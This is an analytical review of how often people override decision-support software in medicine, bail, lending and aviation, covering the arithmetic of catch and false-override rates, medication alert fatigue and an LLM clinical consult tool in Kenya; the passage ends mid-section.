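# Override rates in medicine, courts, lending and aviation, and what they imply for human review of more capable AI

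## What an override is and what its rate can show

Many institutions use software that gives advice and leave the final decision to a person. The software might warn a doctor that two drugs interact, recommend bail for a defendant, recommend refusing a loan, or instruct a pilot to climb. An *override* is a decision by the person that departs from the software's advice. *Deference* is following the advice, whether or not the person checked it. The *override rate* is the number of overrides divided by the number of cases in which the software gave advice.

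Some laws require a person to oversee an automated system, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk AI. These laws rest on the expectation that the person will correct the system when it is wrong. The override rate can be calculated from software logs of the system's output and what the person then did, but it is an incomplete test of that expectation. Spanish police, for example, use VioGén, a program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives two possible explanations. Officers may have trusted a good tool, or they may have exercised little judgment of their own. The 95% figure can't show which is right, partly because of what happens during a review and partly because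 of arithmetic.

### The steps of a review

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a radiologist who reviews the findings of software that checks head CT scans for bleeding. It describes oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides, and then intervenes or lets the output stand. Dividing this loop into smaller steps helps when counting overrides. The software produces an output. The radiologist notices it, forms a judgment of the scan, compares that judgment with the output, and acts. The radiologist may also record a reason, and someone may later learn whether the patient was bleeding.

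A system's output may come too late to matter, or the information needed to check it may be in another program. If the output is only "no bleeding", with no probability or marked region, the radiologist has to read the scan from scratch.

Noticing a problem is hard. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and acts once the evidence seems strong enough. People do this badly when nothing happens for long stretches. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, was watching a television show on a phone.

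A person's judgment depends partly on when they see the advice. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a sequential arrangement, in which the person commits to an answer before seeing the advice, from a concurrent one, in which the case and the advice appear together. Many workplaces use the concurrent arrangement. A radiologist who sees the software's finding along with the scan may never form an independent view, and nobody can say afterwards what that view would have been. The sequential arrangement also has a drawback, because people tend to stick to their first guess.

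The reviewer has to know what the output means to compare the two answers. Judges and police in the Basque Country received scores from a tool that rates the risk of severe partner violence. They reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the scores, and in some cases they simply went along with the tool.

A reviewer who spots an error may still not correct it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, and advisers were formally allowed to change the result. But they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

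The last two steps often do not happen. Some systems never ask for a reason, and some outcomes never come to light.

A log that records only the system's output and the reviewer's action omits the reason for the action. An entry that shows deference could come from a radiologist who read the scan and agreed, one who did not look at it, or one who disagreed but lacked the authority to say so.

### What gets counted

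Automated advice comes in two forms. In a *recommendation*, the system proposes a decision and a person reviews it, as with the bleeding detector. In a *warning*, the system checks something the person has already done or is about to do, as when a prescribing program flags a dose. A system that makes recommendations produces one for every case, so its override rate covers them all. A warning system produces output only when one of its rules fires, and its override rate therefore leaves out every order that triggered no warning, including any dangerous ones. In one emergency department in Seoul, 374,133 medication orders set off 39,286 warnings over about ten months, so an override rate for that system covers roughly a tenth of the orders.

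Warnings also differ in whether the doctor has to respond. A pop-up warning blocks the order until the doctor clicks a button or gives a reason. A passive warning is a line of text on the screen that the doctor can ignore, so the record looks the same whether the doctor considered and rejected the advice or never read it.

The Seoul department used passive warnings, and its measured override rate depended heavily on how an override was defined. An earlier study at the hospital used only the order log and put the rate at 61.9%. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, also read the patients' records and found a rate of 92.9%, or 355 of 382 sampled warnings. Many doctors had dropped an order after the warning and then entered the identical order again within 48 hours, which the log had counted as compliance. These re-orders do not explain the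 entire gap between the two studies, because Park and colleagues sampled from 20 drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, and the hospital had meanwhile changed its rule database. Within the sample, however, doctors had overridden at least 155 of the 182 warnings that the log counted as obeyed.

Delay can also inflate the override count, when a person follows advice so late that the log records a refusal. Clumsy execution can inflate it too, as when a pilot tries to obey an instruction to climb but pulls back too gently. Strictly, neither is an override, because neither person decided against the advice.

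Agreement is also ambiguous, because a reviewer might have made the same decision without seeing the recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examines a pretrial score in Dane County, Wisconsin, that recommends either cash bail or release on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The score existed for every hearing, but the judge saw it only in a randomly chosen subset. The judge departed from the recommendation in 24.5% of the 948 cases where the score was shown, and the judge's decision differed from it in 30.1% of the 943 cases where it was hidden. Showing the score therefore raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points, from about 70% to about 75%.

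For this reason some researchers use a narrower denominator. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that the decision-maker takes the AI's recommendation when the human and AI recommendations differ. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also looks only at disagreements, and separates those where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. It identifies disagreements using either the person's own first answer or the answers of a control group that worked without AI. The choice of denominator can change the override rate tenfold. Suppose that a reviewer handles 1,000 cases, would have reached the system's answer unaided in 900, and overrides the system in 40 of the other 100. The override rate is 4% of all cases and 40% of disagreements. Both figures are correct, but rates from two fields can be compared only if they use the same denominator.

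### The arithmetic of review

For a yes/no decision with a correct answer, whether overrides help depends on three quantities. The system's accuracy, *a*, is the share of its outputs that are right. The reviewer's *catch rate*, *c*, is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The *false-override rate*, *f*, is the share of right outputs that the reviewer changes.

Every case then falls into one of four groups. The system is right and the reviewer leaves it alone, which happens in a share *a*(1 − *f*) of cases. The system is right and the reviewer changes it: *af*. The system is wrong and the reviewer corrects it: (1 − *a*)*c*. Or the system is wrong and the error stands: (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*). The final decision is right in the first group and the third, so

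accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

and the overrides are the second group and the third, so

override rate = *af* + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Subtracting *a* from the first formula gives the change that the reviewer makes, (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*. Review raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *af*, or in other words if more than half of the overrides are right. (This relies on there being only two possible answers. A doctor who rejects a wrong dose can still choose another wrong dose.)

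The condition is hard to meet when the system is accurate. At *a* = 0.95 there are 19 right outputs for every wrong one, so the catch rate has to be more than 19 times the false-override rate. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 outputs from such a system, 950 right and 50 wrong. Reviewer A catches 60% of the wrong outputs and wrongly changes 1% of the right ones. Reviewer B catches 4% and wrongly changes 3.95%.

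| Of 1,000 outputs | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | 30 | 2 |
| Right outputs wrongly changed | 9.5 | 37.5 |
| Total overrides | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| Right decisions after review | 970.5 | 914.5 |

Both reviewers override about 4% of cases, but A raises accuracy from 95% to about 97%, while B lowers it to about 91.5%. An institution that looked only at the override rate could not tell which reviewer was improving decisions and which was making them worse.

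B is close to a reviewer who picks outputs to change at random. Schoeffer and colleagues, who use the same four-way accounting, prove that a reviewer who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones can at best equal the system on average, and only by never overriding it. They also calculate the range of final accuracy possible at a given override rate. For a 95% accurate system and a 4% override rate, that range is 91% to 99%. The Spanish police figure is no more informative. If we assume, only for this calculation, that VioGén was right in 95% of cases, officers who overrode 5% could have reached a final accuracy anywhere from 90% to 100%.

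A very high or very low override rate does limit how much a reviewer can be helping. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases, at most 5 overrides per 100 cases can be useful, so a reviewer who overrides more than 10 per 100 must be doing net harm. A reviewer who overrides one case in a thousand cannot add more than a tenth of a percentage point to accuracy. But the first inference requires knowing *a*, which is often in dispute.

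An experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) illustrates the formulas. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI model that the researchers had arranged to be right in exactly 75% of cases. Participants overrode the advice 30.5% of the time. Overrides of right advice made up 20.8 percentage points of that and overrides of wrong advice 9.7, so *f* was about 28% and *c* about 39%. Final accuracy was roughly 64%, below the 75% they would have scored by always following the advice. The study excluded car dealers and professional appraisers, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about experts.

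The same study also compared two ways of presenting the AI's advice. Some participants saw only the overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with an explanation for each. The second group was more accurate (66.9% against 61.8%) but caught fewer of the AI's errors (35.4% against 43.8%). It was more accurate overall because it overrode correct advice less often, about 23% of the time against 32%, and three quarters of the advice was correct. The more detailed display mostly made people agree with the AI more. Accuracy after review, taken alone, can therefore mislead in the same way as the override rate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, makes the general point that people who always follow an accurate system will perform well even though they are only complying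 with it.

Bail judges can differ in the same way as Reviewers A and B. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared judges in a large mid-Atlantic city with the risk algorithm that advised them. A tenth of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did worse. The two groups overrode at similar rates, as the arithmetic allows, and did so at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The difference seems to have come from their use of *private information*, meaning facts about the case that the person has and the system lacks, though the evidence for this is only suggestive.

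### When the two errors differ in cost

So far this section has treated correcting an error and spoiling a right answer as equally important, but in practice they rarely are. The EDPS contrasts banking, where flagging a legitimate payment as fraud annoys a customer, with breast cancer screening, where a missed tumour can be fatal. If correcting a wrong output prevents a loss of *L* and spoiling a right one causes a loss of *K*, review reduces the expected loss when (1 − *a*)*cL* exceeds *afK*. The reduction must also be large enough to justify the time the review takes.

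Suppose a screening program is right 95% of the time and its errors are mostly missed cancers. A reviewer catches 30% of the errors but wrongly changes 5% of the right outputs, which mostly leads to needless follow-ups. Per 1,000 cases, that is 15 corrections and 47.5 needless follow-ups, so accuracy falls by more than three points. The review is still worth having if a missed cancer is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a needless follow-up, and most people would put the ratio far higher.

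This argument can justify too much. Reviewer B would also pass the test if a missed error did about 19 times as much harm as a spoiled right answer. But at that ratio, reversing every output of the system would do more good than harm, which is a sign that the system's threshold is in the wrong place, not that B reviews well. Anyone who claims that the stakes justify a low-accuracy reviewer therefore needs to say which errors that reviewer catches, and whether moving the threshold would catch them with less harm.

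A person's *c* and *f* also change with the time available, the display (as in the used-car experiment) and the system. For example, *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports that in face recognition, people's detection rate for false matches fell by more than half at the strictest system setting.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*Automation bias* is accepting automated advice without enough checking, including when it is wrong, and it lowers *c*. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgment, and it raises *f*.

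The literature on AI advice also uses the terms over-reliance and under-reliance, in two senses. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* applies them to single decisions, so accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues apply them to totals, so a person over-relies if they accept a larger share of the advice than is right. By the second definition, the used-car buyers under-relied, since they accepted 69.5% of advice that was 75% right. By the first, they often did both. The first definition is more useful for judging review, because a person can accept the right number of outputs but choose the wrong ones.

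A poor rate alone doesn't establish either bias. Reviewers may catch few errors because the information on the screen doesn't reveal them. Calling a low catch rate automation bias implies that the reviewers would have done better without the advice or by checking it properly, and showing that requires a comparison with people who worked unaided or had more time. A doctor who rejects many correct recommendations may distrust computers, but may also be tired or have been taught an older guideline.

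### Selective outcomes

Computing *c* and *f* requires knowing whether the output was right in every case, which is often impossible. A judge may learn whether a released defendant comes back to court, but never learns what a detained defendant would have done. This is the problem of *selective outcomes*, in which the decisions themselves determine which results are visible. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized it in machine learning in 2017 as *The Selective Labels Problem*, a name many papers use.

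The recorded outcomes of overridden cases can't by themselves show whether the score or the judge was right. Suppose a score marks 100 defendants as high-risk, the judge releases 40 of them anyway, and 8 of the 40 miss their court date. That 20% failure rate doesn't establish that the score exaggerates the danger, because the judge did not choose the 40 at random. They may have had jobs, or family in the courtroom, and half of the other 60 might have absconded if released. The score could then be right about the group as a whole and the judge right about the exceptions. It is equally possible that the judge chose on a hunch and was lucky, and the court records would look the same in both cases.

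This gap also affects some overrides more than others. In the Dane County experiment, the judge who saw the score overrode it 232 times. The judge was more lenient than the recommendation in 162 of these cases, and in the other 70 demanded cash bail where the recommendation was a signature bond. If a lenient override goes badly, the court finds out. But when the judge demands cash bail, nobody observes how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. An audit based on outcomes can therefore detect mistaken leniency but can rarely detect needless harshness, which gives a judge who thinks about such audits a reason to err toward harshness.

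The same difficulty arises wherever a decision controls what happens next. When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant has no chance to repay it. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts that statisticians have known this problem in medicine as verification bias since the 1980s. Doctors select patients for a definitive test because they look ill, and only those patients get a definitive answer.

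### Evidence that can judge an override

Four kinds of evidence get past the bare rate, each at a price.

In expert chart review, clinicians use the patient's record to judge whether the advice and the response to it were appropriate. A systematic review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that panels of physicians, pharmacists and nurses typically write criteria for each type of warning, revise them until they agree, and check the doctor's stated reason against the chart and the guidelines. Three clinicians reviewed the 382 Seoul warnings and judged only 28 relevant to the patient. Doctors had overridden 355 of the warnings, and the reviewers judged 340 of those overrides justified. The 93% override rate alone could not distinguish these justified overrides from negligence, nor could it show that doctors had also overridden 15 of the 28 relevant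 warnings. Chart review is limited by disagreement among experts. Agreement among the Seoul reviewers was moderate on whether a warning was relevant and only fair on whether the doctor had responded properly.

Random assignment shows the advice in some cases and withholds it in others by chance, so any difference in the decisions comes from the advice. It also partly solves the problem of selective outcomes. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the difference between judges' error rates with and without the score can be calculated from such data, even though neither rate can. Chance makes the two groups of defendants alike, so the share who would have behaved well if released is the same in both and cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other. This method measures the average effect of giving advice over many cases, but cannot identify which particular overrides were mistakes.

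In *shadow mode*, an institution runs the system and logs its output without showing it to the people who decide, as hospitals sometimes do before adopting a diagnostic tool. The Dane County hearings where judges did not see the score were in effect run this way. Shadow mode shows how often people's own decisions match the system's and in which cases they differ, but not how people behave once they see the advice.

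*Seeded errors* are known wrong outputs placed among real ones to test whether reviewers notice them. They measure the catch rate directly, because whoever planted them knows the right answers. Airport-style X-ray screening has long used a version of this idea. Software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into the images at unpredictable moments, and the operator learns at once whether they found or missed each one. The EDPS recommends the technique for keeping reviewers alert, but that effect complicates measurement, because a catch rate from people who expect tests may not hold where nobody tests them. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, since the catch rate for cruder errors will overstate how well reviewers catch real ones.

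A report of a catch rate from seeded errors should also state how much checking the reviewer could do. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted defects in drafts of financial briefs and varied how many figures the reviewer could look up. The reviewer was an AI model, so its catch rates do not apply to people. It caught none of the defects with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

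## Medication warnings that clinicians dismiss

When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software uses a database of rules to check it against the patient's allergies, other prescriptions, age and kidney test results. If a rule matches, a warning appears, usually as a pop-up that interrupts the order. The doctor can cancel the order, change the drug or the dose, or override the warning and carry on. Some systems require a reason for an override, usually picked from a list.

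Medication warnings often appear when nothing is wrong. For example, an order for plain acetaminophen (paracetamol) sets off an allergy warning if the patient has a recorded allergy to a painkiller that combines it with an opioid such as oxycodone. Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston looked at 99 cases in which intensive care staff overrode an acetaminophen allergy warning, and only 10 involved a recorded allergy to acetaminophen alone. In the same units, switching a patient from one blood thinner to another often set off an interaction warning because the software still treated the first drug as active.

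### How often clinicians override, and how often they are right

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, which covers 23 studies up to early 2019, found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the warnings they saw. Chart reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Ranges this wide are not very informative until they are split by setting and type of warning, which three studies from Boston allow.

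The first study covers outpatient practices from 2009 to 2011. Clinicians there overrode 52.6% of the 157,483 warnings set off by about two million medication orders. Reviewers checked 600 of these overrides against patients' charts and judged 53% appropriate. The second study covers three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital, where clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug warnings, and about 60% of the overrides were appropriate. (The 46.2% at the bottom of the review's range comes from this same study, but seems to cover more types of warning.) The third study covers the Brigham intensive care units in 2016 and 2017. Staff there overrode 88.5% of 24,231 warnings, and reviewers judged 81.6% of 2,448 selected overrides appropriate.

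The first number in each table cell is the share of warnings that clinicians overrode, and the second is the share of reviewed overrides that were appropriate.

| Type of warning | Outpatients, 2009–2011 | Hospital inpatients, 2009–2012 | Intensive care, 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% / 92% | 82% / 97% | 84% / 83% |
| Drug interaction | 60% / 12% | 68% / 62% | 92% / 82% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% / 82% | 52% / 98% | – |
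| Kidney function | 78% / 12% | – / 2% | 97% / 88% |
| Patient's age | 79% / 39% | – / 26% | 2% / 14% |
| Dose | – | – | 97% / 44% |

Only the allergy row is consistent. Clinicians override most allergy warnings, and they are nearly always right to do so. AHRQ PSNet (2019), a patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, summarizes a study of more than 150,000 allergy warnings. Reviewers judged over 96% of the overrides appropriate, often because the patient had already taken the drug without trouble.

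In the kidney row, nearly all the overrides were wrong in two studies and nearly all were right in the third, but the warning rules had changed in between. Staff had made the kidney warnings in the hospital's older, home-grown software as specific as possible, so a clinician who dismissed one was usually making a mistake. In 2015 the hospital moved to a commercial system, and the number of warnings of all kinds rose about fivefold. Half of the kidney overrides in the intensive care study concerned electrolytes such as potassium, for which the old system had no active warnings. The researchers considered these electrolyte warnings clinically insignificant.

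Clinicians most often justify overriding an interaction warning by saying they will monitor the patient. This is usually true in intensive care, where patients are already attached to monitors, so the override can be sound there. The same override can be careless for an outpatient, who goes home. A stated intention to monitor is therefore weak evidence that anyone did. Even in the intensive care sample, staff added instructions on when to withhold the drug for only 18 of the 41 dose warnings, which were mostly about sedatives.

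Drug interaction warnings are the most studied kind. Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues (2022), in *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, collected 34 studies with override rates from 55% to 98%. In the largest study, clinicians at ten American sites overrode 91% of about 3.1 million warnings. Some of the spread comes from differences in how studies count overrides. Two studies appear to cover the same 24,849 primary-care warnings in Massachusetts, but one reports that 60% were overridden and the other 55%. Estimates of how many overrides were appropriate are just as fragile. In the earlier review, the lowest estimate for interaction warnings is 0%, but it is based on only 15 overrides, all from cases in which the clinician had given "inaccurate warning" as the reason.

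Most of these numbers describe rule-based systems before 2020, and newer data from such systems are similar. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction warnings in 2020. A September 2026 review, *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, still puts override rates for allergy warnings in hospitals above 90%.

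### Why most overrides can be right

Suppose a system shows 1,000 warnings and 70 of them point to a real danger, about the share Park and colleagues found in their Seoul sample. A doctor who reads every warning and obeys only those 70 will correctly override the other 93%. If another doctor overrides all 1,000 without reading them, 93% of those overrides will also be appropriate, but 70 dangerous orders will go through.

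An appropriateness rate should therefore be compared with the rate doctors would get by dismissing every warning. In Seoul, dismissing all 382 sampled warnings would have been appropriate in 92.7% of cases, so a rate near that level would not show that the doctors had read the warnings. It is more informative to measure relevant and irrelevant warnings separately. If an irrelevant warning counts as a wrong output, the catch rate *c* is the share of irrelevant warnings that doctors dismiss, and the false-override rate *f* is the share of relevant warnings that they dismiss. In Seoul *f* was 54% (15 of 28), with a wide margin of error because there were so few cases.

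Reading warnings also takes time. If 70 of every 1,000 warnings are relevant, a doctor has to read about 14 to find one worth acting on. If the first dozen were pointless, clicking "override" becomes a habit, and the dangerous warning appears in the same kind of window with the same button. Irrelevant warnings could therefore do harm beyond wasting time, because doctors may give less attention to the relevant ones.

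Patients seem to be injured more often when clinicians wrongly dismiss a warning. In the Boston intensive care study, reviewers who did not know whether an override had been appropriate searched the charts for injuries from the drug concerned. They found 16.5 possible or definite injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. But they found only 56 injuries in all, and the drug was only a possible cause of 52. Many of the injuries were changes in a heart tracing.

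### Is it fatigue?

This habit is usually called *alert fatigue*, meaning that clinicians stop engaging with warnings because there are too many or because too few are relevant. The literature often infers fatigue from a high override rate, which is circular. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) searched 22 systematic reviews for an explicit criterion for when fatigue is present. It found one, which used the number of warnings as a stand-in for fatigue. Only three of the 22 reviews reported how many overrides were appropriate.

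Ray and colleagues also argue that if fatigue were the main cause, clinicians would override all types of warning at similar rates, because they would no longer be taking in the content. In the Boston outpatient data, override rates instead ranged from 24% for one kind of interaction warning to 85% for suggestions to use a drug on the approved list. Overrides of warnings about specific drug pairs were among the most often inappropriate, yet clinicians overrode several other types of warning more often. Ray and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have underrated these interactions, or that the warnings were badly designed. Cutting the number of interaction warnings would do little for a doctor who reads them and thinks they are exaggerated, and it could remove some that were needed. Stating the severity more clearly might work better.

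The intensive care figures are even harder to explain by simple fatigue, in which staff stop reading warnings altogether. The same staff overrode 97% of kidney warnings but only 2% of age warnings. They could still have learned to recognize an allergy or kidney warning by its heading and click past it. That kind of fatigue would also produce different override rates for different types of warning, so the test by Ray and colleagues can't rule it out.

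If fatigue comes from the number of warnings, people who see more warnings should dismiss a larger share of them. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that prescribers who received more than 20 kidney warnings overrode 90.5% of them, while the others overrode 70%. But prescribers who see many such warnings probably also have more patients with long-standing kidney disease, whose drugs they may have settled long ago. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 articles, reports that more frequent warnings raised acceptance in one study and lowered it in another.

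Trends in override rates also differ by type of warning. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) cites an override rate of 86.3% for allergy warnings, a rate that had risen over the years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings about painkillers such as ibuprofen for patients whose genes slow the drug's breakdown. The number of these warnings rose from 232 in 2020 to 612 in 2024, while the override rate stayed between 34% and 40%.

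Clinicians overrode 60% of painkiller warnings when the patient had taken such a drug before, but only about 4% when the patient had not. Override rates also ranged from 4% in emergency medicine to 57% in rheumatology, where many patients have presumably taken these drugs for years. These overrides look much more like judgments about the patient than the result of exhaustion, though having tolerated a painkiller once does not show that a longer course is safe.

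Ray and colleagues recommend that researchers first establish how often clinicians respond appropriately, then count as fatigue only a sustained fall from that baseline that other causes don't explain. They say this measure is untested. Until someone tests it, it is reasonable to guess that fatigue causes some overrides, but fatigue is a poor explanation of the overall override rate.

### Fewer and better warnings

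*Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* sorts the influences on acceptance into 75 factors, 33 of which had a clear measured effect. Researchers had tested only 12 factors through interventions. In a study of 50,788 interaction warnings, the odds of acceptance were 1.74 times higher as severity rose and 4.75 times higher with better visual display. After one hospital introduced severity levels, a new display, and rules better fitted to the patient, prescribers accepted warnings about four times as often. The number of warnings recorded there rose from 1,087 in the eight months before the change to 2,630 in the eight months after, which also suggests that acceptance depends on more than the volume of warnings.

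The evidence that filtering warnings restores clinicians' attention is weaker than it seems. At one hospital, pharmacists accepted 4.9% of interaction warnings before the hospital switched some of them off and 15.6% afterward. But the rate could have risen even if pharmacists responded to the remaining warnings as before. If they had accepted 49 of 1,000 warnings, and the hospital then removed 686 that they always dismissed, they would accept 49 of the remaining 314, or 15.6%. Such filtering is useful because it saves time. To show that it also restores attention, a study would have to find that pharmacists accept more of the remaining warnings than they did before.

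Counting what patients receive avoids this problem. In one trial, nine Dutch intensive care units switched in random order to a system that warned only of drug interactions that are high-risk in intensive care. After the switch, patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations per 1,000 drugs given. Five of the units had used interaction warnings before and four had not, so the result mixes the effect of better warnings with the effect of having any warnings at all.

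*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, which includes the Dutch trial, reviewed 69 studies and found that warnings improved prescribing in 58. A system can evidently be useful even when clinicians dismiss most of its warnings, because a 90% override rate still leaves one in ten that may change an order. Results varied by type of warning. Allergy warnings improved prescribing in all four studies that isolated them, while interaction warnings did so in five of ten. Results also varied with study quality, with 50 of 56 non-randomized studies finding a benefit, compared with 8 of 13 randomized trials. Only about ten studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found an improvement.

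*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, the same US agency's review of research up to April 2023, finds moderate evidence that these systems reduce medication errors and weak evidence that they reduce injuries. It also warns against relying on the early successes, which came from hospitals that built and tuned their own software. Most American hospitals now use vendor products that are less tailored to local needs.

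### Hard stops

A hospital can also make warnings harder to dismiss. Penn Medicine distinguishes a soft stop, which only displays a warning, from a hard stop, which blocks the order. Its researchers tested a "nearly hard stop" on orders that would combine warfarin, a blood thinner, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because taking both greatly increases the risk of bleeding. It blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

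The hospital's ethics board at first rejected the trial because it thought the new block would so obviously work that withholding it from half the clinicians would be unethical. The trial eventually ran from August 2006 to February 2007 and randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the block or to the usual procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened. A warning counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. The success rate was 57.2% with the block and 13.5% with the usual procedure. The board ended the trial early because four patients in the block group had waited too long for a drug they needed, though none of them was harmed.

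So the block changed behavior roughly four times as often, but the trial counted a cancellation as a success even when the clinician gave up on a necessary antibiotic. Some patients do need both drugs (about 300 a year received them at Penn's hospitals), and for them an override is the right decision. In the earlier formulas, a hard stop lowers both *f*, the share of right warnings that people dismiss, and *c*. It makes sense where nearly every warning is right and a delay does little harm.

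Hard stops may also need to be rare to be well received. TechTarget, a trade news site, describes a review of hard-stop studies in which one research team said its hard stops were well received because they appeared infrequently. A hospital that turned every important warning into a hard stop might lose that goodwill.

### Machine-learning filters

Newer systems use machine learning to decide which orders should trigger a warning. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a January 2026 collection of case studies, describes one such product, MedAware, at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. Compared with the hospital's older rule-based system, MedAware produced nearly 100 times fewer warnings, which were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescription changes.

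Those numbers are impressive, but the last one is ambiguous. If it means eight times as many changes per warning, then the new system, with a hundredth of the warnings, prompted only about a twelfth as many changes in total. That could still be an improvement if most of the lost changes were trivial, but the hospital may also have lost some useful corrections. Comparing rates can't show which happened.

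In a study at two Boston medical centers, the same product generated 10,668 warnings, 68.2% of which the existing software would not have produced. Reviewers judged 79.7% of a random sample clinically valid. In Seoul, only 7% of warnings were relevant, though the reviewers used different criteria and the Seoul sample came from warnings that doctors often dismissed. If figures like the Boston ones hold up elsewhere, dismissing warnings unread would no longer be nearly safe, because it would be wrong about four times in five.

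The way a filter learns is a more serious difficulty. The easiest training data are the clinicians' own responses, on the theory that a warning everybody overrides is useless. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) points out that a filter trained this way may perpetuate poor decisions, and that data from a single organization may not carry over to others. In the Boston outpatient data, clinicians overrode 78% of kidney warnings and 77% of allergy warnings, but reviewers found only 12% of the kidney overrides appropriate, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides. A filter that learned only from overrides would treat the two types almost alike, so it would suppress the mostly useful kidney warnings along with the mostly useless allergy ones.

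Another approach is to base the filter on facts about the patient. The same 2026 study searches records for earlier times a patient received a drug, and notes that the patient tolerates it. An allergy warning that contradicts this note becomes a candidate for removal, regardless of how doctors responded to earlier warnings. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* describes a prototype called HELIOT that combines doctors' free-text notes on past reactions with data on each drug's ingredients. It was more accurate than rule-based warnings, but the test used synthetic patients. The review also raises the question of whether such software should be allowed to correct the allergy record itself. That would prevent the false warnings, but any error by the software would stay in the record until someone noticed it.

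However a hospital filters its warnings, the suppressed ones no longer appear in its override log, so the log will show fewer overrides whether the filter removed useless warnings or important ones. To find out which it removed, the hospital has to keep recording the suppressed warnings without showing them to clinicians ("shadow mode") and have pharmacists check a sample against the patients' charts.

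## AI second opinions on diagnosis and treatment

Medication warnings rely on rules that check one order at a time, whereas a large language model can read the notes from a whole consultation and comment on the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment. Some of the best evidence on how clinicians respond to such advice comes from Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. They treat people of all ages for nearly everything, often with no specialist to ask.

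Penda introduced a tool called AI Consult in February 2024. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes this first version, which gave feedback only when clinicians pressed a button. They used it in about 60% of visits, and Penda's staff found many cases in which clinicians had not acted on correct advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, from January 2025, which needs no button. Each time a clinician fills in a key part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the drugs, and moves on, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

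Green means no concerns and appears as a checkmark. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem, and a pop-up blocks the record until the clinician acknowledges it. The clinician can then change the plan or keep it.

Penda had to experiment with when to run the check. It first considered waiting until the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan, and taking it back was awkward. Early versions also showed too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Penda relaxed that threshold, but missing vital signs still triggered a red alert.

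### The "left in red" rate

When a clinician changes the record after a red alert, the most serious kind, the model checks the record again and may return a less serious colour. To measure whether clinicians acted on red alerts, Penda used the "left-in-red" rate, which is the share of all visits where the model's last output for at least one part of the record was red.

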